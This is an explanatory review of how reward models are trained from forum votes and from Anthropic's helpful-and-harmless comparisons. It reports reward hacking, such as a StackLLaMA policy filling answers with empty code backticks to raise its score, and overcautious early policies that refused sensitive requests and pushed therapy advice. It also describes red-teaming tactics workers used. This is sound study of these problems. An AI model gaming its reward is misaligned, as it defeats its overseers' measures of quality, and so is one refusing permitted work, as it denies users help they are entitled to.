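Language modeling alone made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the models had already done so much of it. Using both losses together worked better than using either alone or skipping PMP, on summaries and on a test of common sense. The researchers saw the same pattern with their other data.

The researchers guessed that a model trained on the preference loss alone learns "trivial" features, such as length or how often certain words occur, and that also training it to predict the text keeps it focused on the language. They did not check what the models had learned. In the DialogRPT study, the length rule was only 53% accurate, which suggests that length explains little of the voting on Reddit. But a model may still learn a weak signal like length long before a stronger one that is harder to learn.

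### Borrowed tests

Anthropic had not yet published its own conversation data, so Askell and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their models on datasets from other groups. Only OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons were real preferences between responses. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense, in which a system picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. The researchers paired each correct continuation with a wrong one. ETHICS is a collection of five datasets of moral judgments. One already consists of pairs, because the task is to say which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person involved. The other four have yes-or-no labels, for example on whether an action is acceptable. For these, the researchers added the right label to one copy of the text and the wrong label to another, then marked the correctly labeled copy as better.

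Those four datasets therefore have nearly the same form as the good/bad pairs, in which the same text appears once with the right tag and once with the wrong one. They are four of the seven datasets in the average, so part of the advantage of good/bad training may come from this resemblance rather than from easier unscrambling.

Earlier in the same paper, the researchers compared reward models with models that imitate the better answer on these datasets. The reward models did much better on the TL;DR comparisons, HellaSwag and the pleasantness dataset, where quality is a matter of degree. On the yes-or-no datasets, the two performed about equally. Learning preferences therefore helped most on ranked data, even though good/bad data worked better as preparation.

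With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference model pre-training (PMP) clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. All three sources of pre-training data helped the 52-billion-parameter model, even though programming questions and repaired encyclopedia entries have little in common with summaries of Reddit posts.

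The votes may not have been essential. In another experiment, the researchers kept the better Reddit comment of each pair but replaced the worse one with a comment written by a language model. Training on these pairs worked significantly better than training on pairs of human comments for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, with mixed results on ETHICS. The wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the TL;DR summaries are also machine-written, so part of what carried over was probably the ability to spot machine-written text. DialogRPT had gained most of its accuracy from the same ability.

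### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

Askell and colleagues had asked whether votes save human labels. The researchers behind *WorldPM* asked whether a reward model keeps improving as it trains on more votes. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, without any fine-tuning on human comparisons. They tested the results on standard collections of preference pairs:

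| Training data | People's choices between chatbot answers | Questions with a checkable answer | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Quora, filtered by a reward model | 62.2% | 62.9% | 76.1% | 85.4% | 74.4% |
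| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

The last three columns are mixed benchmarks that include conversation, code, reasoning or safety. Stack Exchange scored higher than Reddit and unfiltered Quora on all five tests. The researchers attribute this to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control, which removes answers with little content. Its subject matter cannot be the main reason, because pairs about mathematics alone did nearly as well as pairs from the full range of topics, even on general conversation.

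Their filtering experiment fits this explanation. They used an existing reward model to discard pairs in which it scored the lower-voted answer higher. Quora's results improved by up to 16 points, while most of Stack Exchange's changed by a point or less. However, models trained on the filtered pairs also pick up that reward model's standards. When the researchers trained models on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs, those models were right on only 23–25% of RMB pairs, so reversing their choices would have made them right about 76% of the time. The researchers concluded that the discarded pairs express real but conflicting preferences rather than noise. It is equally plausible that the votes in these pairs favored the worse answer. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the benchmarks may share the filter's standards.

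For the main experiment, the researchers collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They treated acceptance as one extra upvote, and any difference in score was enough to make a pair. An accepted answer with 10 votes therefore scores 11 and ranks below an answer with 14. Under the 2021 rule, the two answers tie.

Pairs with small vote differences were nearly as useful for training as pairs with large ones. Training on pairs 1 or 2 votes apart gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 84–86% for larger gaps, but the other four tests showed no consistent disadvantage, and the smallest gaps did best on RM-Bench. Small gaps often reflect luck, but having enough pairs can make up for these random errors.

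### What improved with more votes

The benefits of more data depended on the kind of test. The researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss during training and sorted their tests into three groups.

Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted error, miss the question or leave something out. The loss of all three models on these tests fell by roughly the same percentage each time the amount of data doubled.

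In objective tests, the model must choose the correct solution to a problem in subjects such as mathematics, programming or science. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. This agrees with the 2021 finding that only large models benefit, although the size required depends on the test.

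Subjective tests record which answer people, or GPT-4 in their place, liked better. More votes brought no lasting improvement on these tests at any model size, and sometimes made the loss worse. Style explains only part of this. As training progressed, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many judges continued to reward both. When the researchers corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still did not help.

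The researchers also had the reward models choose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, then scored those choices on two AI-judged benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask the judge to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, its choices were best after only 600,000. The benefit of training on more votes therefore depended on the judge's instructions.

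The training records also support the guess about trivial features. Very early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of the held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter answer had won. The first figure then hardly changed, while the second rose slowly as the model saw more data. Length also influenced the models' choices more than the voters' choices. The paper describes training with the preference loss alone, so models can apparently get past this stage without a language-modeling loss. Anthropic's Reddit dataset, with 1.1 million pairs, may have been too small for its models to do the same.

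The good/bad conversion remains untested at this scale. The researchers say they follow Anthropic's "binary" approach, but they describe ordinary training on pairs of answers, without tags. Their results show that a model can learn useful things from votes without the conversion, though the conversion could still help.

### How much labeling do votes save?

The researchers fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets of different sizes, starting either from *WorldPM* or from the same model without training on votes. The paper's headline gains of more than 5% are relative, so a rise from 70.5% to 78.8% counts as 11.7%. In percentage points, after correction for style, the gains were:

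| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Average gain on eight objective tests, 7B | Same, 72B | Gain in predicting people's choices, 7B | Same, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

As in 2021, training on votes helps most when there are few human comparisons, and the larger model gains more when fine-tuning data is scarce. But the 72-billion-parameter model showed no consistent improvement on safety tests, plausibly because Stack Exchange users seldom have to decide whether to answer a dangerous request.

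Other researchers have found a way to prepare a model without votes. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize which two of three answers to a prompt came from the same language model. After fine-tuning on human rankings, their 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. The comparison is not quite even, because their model scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and WorldPM uses no reference. The method resembles Anthropic's experiment with machine-written comments, and any number of language models can supply the data.

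In its description of *WorldPM-72B*, Qwen argues more generally that forum labels come from real people and so must contain patterns that a strong enough model can find, even if the labels look random. It adds that a model would have to understand human preferences in general to predict 90% of the labels. But some predictable patterns don't reflect preferences. Quick answers, for example, get extra votes from greater exposure. Qwen itself recommends fine-tuning the model for a specific task before using it.

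Quantity alone does not seem to be enough for other kinds of preference data either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on almost all the popular open preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on the developers' own curated selection.

*WorldPM* also points out that reward models are needed for a narrower range of tasks than in 2021. Programs can now check many answers in mathematics and code directly, and search tools can help check facts. Developers still need reward models for matters of taste and judgment, where no rule can settle which answer is better. Training on 15 million pairs brought no steady improvement on tests of these matters, and the researchers expect progress to come from better ways of collecting labels rather than from more votes.

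## How did public datasets turn votes into preference labels?

Anthropic did not publish the pairs it had made from Reddit votes. Other researchers could use ELI5, a Facebook dataset of Reddit comments and their scores, but they had to work out which scores they could fairly compare. In 2023, two groups released preference data made from forum votes. Stanford's team used Reddit votes and took posting times into account, while Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used Stack Exchange votes and ignored posting times.

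### A later comment with a higher score

Every example in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains a Reddit post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and two comments that reply directly to it. In SHP, a comment counts as preferred only if it is the newer of the two and has the higher score. Older comments usually have more viewers, so if the newer one scores higher, it is probably because readers liked it more.

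Suppose three people answer the same post. Comment C appears at 08:00 and ends with 90 points, A appears at 09:00 and ends with 40, and B appears at 11:00 and ends with 55. Comparing scores alone would produce three pairs: C over A, C over B, and B over A. SHP keeps only B over A. C had an hour longer than A and three hours longer than B to collect votes, so its lead may come only from the extra time.

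This reasoning depends on how many people saw each comment. Since a score is roughly the number of viewers times the net upvote rate:

rate of B / rate of A = (score of B / score of A) × (viewers of A / viewers of B)

The ratio of the scores is 55/40, or about 1.4. If at least as many people saw A as saw B, the second fraction is at least 1, so B's rate is at least 1.4 times A's. Viewers could have liked A better only if B had at least about 38% more viewers. This could happen if most readers arrive after 11:00, so that A's head start hardly matters, and Reddit's placement leads them to see B first. A higher ratio makes this explanation less likely, since B would need an even larger audience.

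Stanford's description of the dataset reverses the condition in one place, requiring the preferred comment to be "no later than" the other. This is evidently a slip, because the rule is correct in the rest of the description, and a data field records how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared.

### What the rule discards and what it leaves

In the example, C doesn't appear in the dataset because SHP keeps no pair that includes it. SHP also leaves out any comment that comes first and scores highest, even if it is the best answer, and any comment that comes last and scores lowest. If scores fall steadily from the first comment to the last, the post contributes no pairs.

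The rule also introduces its own bias. Early comments win too often in raw vote data, but in SHP the later comment always wins (except in any pairs posted in the same second), so any trait more common in late comments is associated with winning, whether or not readers care about it. Suppose 60% of late comments are long, compared with 40% of early ones, and length has no effect on votes. Among pairs of one long and one short comment, the long one would still win 69% of the time.

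Preferred comments in SHP are longer on average than rejected ones, according to *RRM* (2024). Readers may like detailed answers, so the time rule isn't necessarily the cause. Microsoft's researchers largely avoided the problem in 2020 by comparing replies posted within an hour of each other, regardless of which came first.

Comparing posting times doesn't correct the other weaknesses of votes. Once B has overtaken A, its visible score may attract more votes through herding. If a joke or a confident mistake overtakes a serious answer, it is labeled the preferred response.

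Some comments also depend on context that isn't in the reward model's input. In Stanford's sample pair from r/askculinary, someone asks how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds, and links to a picture. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other warns that raspberry stains on a dress will soon fade, although the question doesn't mention a dress. Voters presumably understood the remark about the dress from the picture or the rest of the discussion.

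### Which posts qualified

Stanford Human Preferences uses posts from 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where people ask questions and value helpful replies. Answers also needed some objective basis, so the dataset includes r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans, where people answer from personal experience.

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| r/askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
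| r/askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| r/askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| r/askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| r/legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| Ten others | 69,854 | 18.1% |

About a quarter of the pairs in Stanford Human Preferences are about cooking and baking. Almost a fifth come from two subreddits that don't fit the dataset's requirement of objectivity very well: r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and r/asksciencefiction, where they discuss fictional worlds. Less than 1% come from r/askhistorians, which has stricter standards.

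Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the team started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time. It then used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each of those. After removing duplicates, it had up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The sample therefore favors popular posts and posts similar to them.

Other filters removed posts and comments whose votes might be hard to interpret:

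- The post had to consist of text rather than a link, date from before 2023, and have a score of at least 10. The team excluded edited posts and posts marked as unsuitable for minors.
- Each comment needed a score of at least 2. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so this means at least one more upvote than downvotes.
- The team excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who wrote the post.
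- It collected at most 50 comments per post.

The threshold for comments is low. A later comment with 3 points counts as preferred to an earlier one with 2, so a single voter can decide the label.

The dataset contains 385,563 pairs. An early notice of it, *predicting helpful responses* (Stevens, 2023), describes them as 385,000 posts, but the dataset draws on 18 subreddits with at most 7,500 posts each, so it can include no more than 135,000 posts. One post can produce many pairs. In the extreme case, if every new comment scored higher than all the earlier ones, 50 comments would give 1,225 pairs, and each comment would appear in 49 of them.

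### What reward models learned from SHP

Stanford's team trained FLAN-T5-xl, a Google language model with about 3 billion parameters, on pairs from all 18 subreddits. On posts that were not in the training data, the model picked the preferred comment in 72–73% of pairs overall and in 65–80% on individual subreddits. These figures cover only pairs where the post and both comments fit within 512 tokens, because training on longer inputs failed.

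The 72% score is hard to judge because Stanford reports no comparison with people or with a rule that always picks the longer comment. The test pairs also follow the time rule, so a model that recognized the typical features of late comments would score well without judging helpfulness.

Stanford's team found that a model trained on one subreddit did poorly on unrelated ones, such as when it was trained on cooking questions and tested on questions about cars. *WorldPM* reports that preferences on Stack Exchange did carry over from one topic to another, and attributes this to consistent habits within a forum community. The findings are compatible because Stack Exchange sites share a voting system and similar rules about answers, while each subreddit has its own customs. The tests also differed, since Stanford's team predicted votes in another subreddit and *WorldPM* used general preference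 benchmarks.

A model easily overfits because the same comments appear in many pairs. The team therefore recommends limiting the number of pairs from each post and making fewer passes through the data, noting that OpenAI trains reward models for only one pass.

Training on less data also helped. On r/askculinary, the team kept only pairs in which one score was at least twice the other, and at most five pairs per post. On test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, the resulting model was more accurate than one trained on all the pairs, and it was about as accurate on the rest. The team applied both limits at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. *WorldPM* found little benefit from excluding pairs with small vote gaps, but it measured gaps as differences rather than ratios, so it treated 2 votes against 1 the same as 101 against 100.

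The team also released two reward models, called SteamSHP, trained on both SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The 3-billion-parameter version reached 72.8% accuracy on the test data, less than a point above the 72.0% of the 780-million-parameter version. The team offered the models for training policies and for judging generated text automatically.

### Stack Exchange Preferences and StackLLaMA

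Hugging Face's Stack Exchange Preferences (2023) comes from a much larger archive. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* gives its size as more than 10 million examples. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a processed version of the data and describes a scoring rule that is the same as Anthropic's logarithmic one from 2021, except that an answer with no upvotes scores −1 instead of 0.

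This rule, too, ignores posting times. If the three comments from the earlier example were Stack Exchange answers, C would score 7 with 90 upvotes, B would score 6 with 55, and A would score 5 with 40, so all three pairs would count. If the asker had accepted A, A's score would rise to 6 and tie with B's. That would leave only C over A and C over B, the two pairs that SHP discards.

Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* turns the scored answers into at most ten pairs per question, so that popular questions do not dominate. It also converts the web pages' formatting into Markdown, which marks headings, lists and code with ordinary characters.

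Hugging Face demonstrated how to use these pairs for RLHF with StackLLaMA. The researchers trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, to imitate Stack Exchange posts. They then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs, keeping another 50,000 for testing, and used it to train the policy with a KL penalty. *Llama-se-rm-peft*, Hugging Face's description of the reward model, states that the aim was to produce answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly. It advises people to check the answers against other sources and notes that the model may copy from its training data word for word.

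*StackLlama* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward sometimes jumped suddenly during training because the policy was writing mostly repeated triple backticks, the characters that mark the start and end of a code block in Markdown. Answers with code tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to give high scores to the backticks themselves. The researchers saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general.

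On a programming site, an answer with working code is often more useful than one without, so the votes were not exactly wrong. But the training pairs contained only answers that people had written for other people, in which backticks nearly always enclosed code. A reward model could not learn from these pairs that empty backticks are worthless.

### SHP-2

Stanford's team combined Reddit and Stack Exchange data in *SHP-2* in July 2023. The dataset has 4.8 million pairs, more than twelve times as many as the original *SHP*, from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It applies the time rule to both sources.

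The team set looser conditions for Stack Exchange because moderation is stricter there. A question needs a score of only 5, and pairs can include answers with negative scores. The team reasoned that a negative score there probably means an answer is wrong rather than offensive, which is useful for a reward model to learn.

The time rule cannot settle whether the higher-scoring answer is better, as one of the pairs shows. On a site for academics, a user asked how an anonymous reviewer should reply if a paper's author asks whether they reviewed it. One answer, which scored 2, mentions a reviewer who later went public and concludes that reviewers can tell the truth if they wish. Another, posted more than six hours later, describes how the physicist Howard Robertson reviewed a paper by Einstein and seems to have helped change Einstein's mind without revealing that he was the reviewer. It scored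 5, so SHP-2 marks it as better. The later answer is more entertaining, but the earlier one addresses the question more directly, and their scores differ by only three.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

Singhal and colleagues used Hugging Face's pairs of Stack Exchange answers to measure how much a reward model trained on votes relies on answer length. The pairs had a modest length bias, with the longer answer getting more votes in 59.6% of them. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100,000 pairs correctly predicted which answer had more votes 70% of the time. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.55. A policy trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 257 tokens, up from 203 before that training.

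The researchers then tried several ways of weakening this link. They balanced the data by removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. They also tried adding pairs in which the lower-voted answer to a question beat a randomly chosen answer to a different question. In another test, they trained a reward model only on pairs for which an earlier model's predictions had been uncertain, since the easy pairs might have made it rely on length. To compare the resulting policies, they used OpenAI language models to choose between answers to 500 test questions.

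| Training pairs for the reward model | Accuracy on votes | Correlation of score with length | Policy's average answer, in tokens | Policy's win rate against the standard policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Balanced by length | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| With added answers to other questions | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Only pairs the earlier model was unsure about | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |

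Balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting votes by 8 points, yet the policy trained against it won more often, with answers that were over 40% shorter. Part of the drop in accuracy was expected, because the test pairs still favored longer answers and a model that ignores length can't use it to predict votes. This result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out votes, since they have the same biases as the training data.

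The judges were language models, which may themselves prefer longer answers. Such a bias would have counted against the balanced policy, so its win is fairly convincing. But balancing did not work on a dataset of machine-labeled conversations, where the scores still followed length closely afterward and the policy won only 44% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula:

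reward = 1 − |length / 250 − 1|

A formula based on a target length gives an answer of 250 tokens the maximum reward of 1 and an answer of 200 tokens a reward of 0.8. The policy trained on this formula beat the starting model 59% of the time. The policy trained on 100,000 vote-derived labels did no better by this measure, winning 58% of the time. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 57% of the time.

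On Stack Exchange, one of the researchers' three datasets, 53% of the reward gain remained after they accounted for length, a sign that the reward model had learned more than length. They suggest that technical questions may depend more on other features, but also that the starting model's answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

### Judging answers from outside the forum

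A reward model trained on votes learns only from answers that forum users wrote in response to the question. In RLHF, it must score answers written by a language model, some of which may not address the question. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such models score these answers.

StackLLaMA's reward model agreed with people's choices on 56.1% of the pairs in WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions. Always picking the longer answer agreed on 56.7%. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project reached 76.5%, but its training data had included WebGPT.

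The researchers also trained a small model on Stack Exchange votes alone. It gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, even ones that people rated highly, and was bad at recognizing answers to the wrong question. When they mixed each question's real answers with about 40 answers to related questions, the model scored 31 on a ranking measure that reaches 100 if the best answer always comes first. The score rose to 64 after they added training pairs in which an answer to the question is labeled as better than an answer to a related question.

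Votes cannot teach a reward model to reject off-topic answers, since such answers seldom appear under a question. Pairs that include them are easy to add, however, and Singhal and colleagues also got a better reward model by using similar pairs. Both results suggest that vote-derived data is weak partly because of which answers the pairs contain, not just how people vote.

SHP did badly in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares different sources and amounts of chatbot training data, using test questions from Anthropic's data. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a newer collection of human comparisons, improved steadily with more data, but models trained on SHP stopped improving or got worse. In every model family, training on SHP left the model worse than it was without the training. Selecting SHP pairs by subject or by score did not close the gap.

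The researchers blame the preference signal, because Reddit scores reflect more than helpfulness, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The chatbots learned to write like the comments in SHP, and a judge compared the results with replies from an AI assistant. As the researchers note, forum comments have a different tone, and the models trained on SHP varied most in answer length. Filtering by subject or score wouldn't change the tone or format, so SHP might have failed this test even with perfect labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) similarly classes SHP as data for online forums, not as a general-purpose dataset like Anthropic's.

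Researchers still use SHP as a standard example of human preferences. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which looks for the most useful training pairs, uses four datasets, of which only SHP is human-labeled. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four SHP subreddits, covering academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and scores the results with the smaller SteamSHP model. Because SteamSHP learned from the same Reddit votes, a higher score shows that a model's answers are closer to what SteamSHP learned, but doesn't show whether the votes favored the more helpful comment.

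## How did Anthropic collect its helpful and harmless data, and what did the models learn from it?

Anthropic paid workers to talk to its own models, which avoided the mismatch between forum comments and an AI assistant's replies. Researchers usually call the resulting dataset HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it.

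Anthropic released the helpfulness data with its 2022 paper and the harmlessness data later. In the paper, Bai and colleagues argue that companies should share such data and keep it separate from commercial data. They also acknowledge the risk that anyone who can train a harmless model can reverse the labels and train a harmful one.

### Two replies at every turn

A worker typed a message, and the interface showed two replies, either from the same model or from two different ones. Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. The worker chose one reply, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from it. Bai and colleagues dropped the choices marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

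For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to say harmful things and chose the more harmful reply. Attacking a system in this way to find its weaknesses is called "red teaming".

The researchers left "helpful" and "harmful" mostly undefined because they wanted to test a training method, but their instructions on helpfulness were fairly detailed. In one example, someone asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. The researchers described an exact price as a terrible response, because the model cannot know it, and praised a reply that admits this, suggests a search engine and gives a rough estimate.

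The researchers instructed red-teaming workers to elicit "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" replies from the model. Partway through the project, they sent their regular workers more ideas. One was to pretend that the model had explained the day before how to rob a bank, and ask for more tips. Another was to ask why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, and see whether the model answered as if they were. The researchers also suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful. A "more harmful" label can therefore refer to anything from criminal advice to a false claim about cooking.

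### A few prolific workers

Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "Master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the researchers first assessed them, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by which replies they chose, because they assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of replies.

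The workers who passed joined others from Upwork in a group of about 30 who received the high-priority tasks. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 19 were white, 20 had a college degree and 26 were between 25 and 54. A larger group from Mechanical Turk did mostly red teaming, so much of what the dataset records as helpful is the opinion of a few dozen people.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. OpenAI's closely supervised TL;DR labelers had agreed with its researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their reward models were also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because the workers' random mistakes average out in training.

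The researchers also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between workers was a poor measure of quality. The better reply was harder to identify in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores.

### Three rounds of collection

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons with successively better models:

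| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Anthropic trained the initial model to respond as if its prompt contained example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The reward models went through preference model pre-training on forum votes and Wikipedia edits before being trained on the workers' choices.

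Like OpenAI, Anthropic collected newer replies to keep its reward model reliable as the policy improved. To test that reliability, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Comparisons between very good replies should make such errors rarer.

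The researchers saw the drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% as a sign of better replies rather than worse labels, since two good replies are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. To test whether the newer data was more useful for training, they trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another with the same number drawn evenly from all three rounds. Workers preferred the second policy.

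On the helpfulness data from the first two rounds, the accuracy of the reward models roughly followed this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, as elsewhere in the paper, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. Reaching 80% with more data alone would take well over a hundred times as many comparisons.

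### Links that do not work

In its instructions, Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful and warned them that the assistant had no internet access and often made up websites. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, although a broken link is one of the easiest falsehoods to check. Bai and colleagues had not expected workers to check facts very much.

The reward models showed a similar weakness. Anthropic's researchers had written pairs of replies to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the best reward model picked the intended reply in 86% of the pairs. It made three mistakes with great confidence, each time preferring a sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, which involved a question about how US presidential elections work, it preferred a long answer that gave the number of electors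 as 270 (there are 538) to a reply suggesting a Google search.

People had written these test replies, while the reward models had learned only from machine-written ones, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed. But workers who do not check facts cannot teach a model to prefer true statements over convincing false ones. The larger policies did improve on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but the researchers expected other methods to work better for honesty because people do not penalize errors that are too subtle for them to notice.

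### Rewarding the reply nobody chose

A more unusual problem with the harmlessness data was that conversations continued from the more harmful reply, which workers were asked to choose. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery, and one reply offers tips while the other says that the assistant does not understand. The worker chooses the tips. For training, the researchers label the other reply as better, but the conversation continues from the tips. When the worker asks for more detail, both of the next replies follow a turn in which the assistant has already agreed to help.

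Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve from turn to turn, while red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted their models to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. But after the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like, because workers had to choose the more harmful of two replies and the conversation continued from that one.

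The question workers answered also gave thoughtful replies little advantage over blunt ones. If one reply says "I can't answer that" and the other explains at length why robbing banks is wrong, neither is very harmful. A worker might mark a weak preference, and the comparison would be dropped, or might judge the longer reply more harmful because it discusses the crime. A flat refusal is about as harmless as a reply can be, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to detect that the request is harmful.

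Many policies from an earlier stage of the project refused too much. They gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their reward scores on red-teaming prompts were near the top of the range found in the harmlessness data, but their scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

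Anthropic asked workers to pick the worse reply for two reasons. This let workers fully exploit a model's weaknesses, which was useful for Anthropic's other research on harm. Also, in early versions of the task, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behavior sometimes got confused when asked to pick the least harmful reply, and made mistakes. Reversing the question probably made the labels more consistent, but it also removed good answers from the later turns.

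### Two qualities in conflict

Bai and colleagues measured how much the helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict by training reward models on different mixtures of the two, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. A score below chance means that a model has learned to prefer the wrong reply. The reply that does what the user asks usually wins in the helpfulness data but usually loses in the harmlessness data.

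A model trained on both parts must therefore identify the kind of request before it can score the reply. Large models were better at this. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion.

Large reward models trained on a mixture of Anthropic's data and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was not a general result of teaching a model several things at once.

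### Replacing the harm labels

Bai and colleagues partly solved excessive refusals by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers would choose the best possible reply, and recommended that others do the same.

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human harm labels with labels from a language model. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and had it answer harmful requests. The model then criticized its answers according to a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers and had it write two replies to each harmful request. A language model judged which reply was better according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. Under one principle, the better reply is the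 one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The researchers combined 182,831 machine-labeled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but when trained for too long, they added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-teaming prompts.

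*Constitutional AI* attributes the earlier evasiveness mainly to workers having rewarded it. A footnote mentions another possible cause, that workers were asked to choose the more harmful reply. If that was the cause, asking for the less harmful reply when collecting new data would help. But if the problem was that workers judged only harm, they would still favor flat refusals, and researchers would have to ask for the best reply overall.

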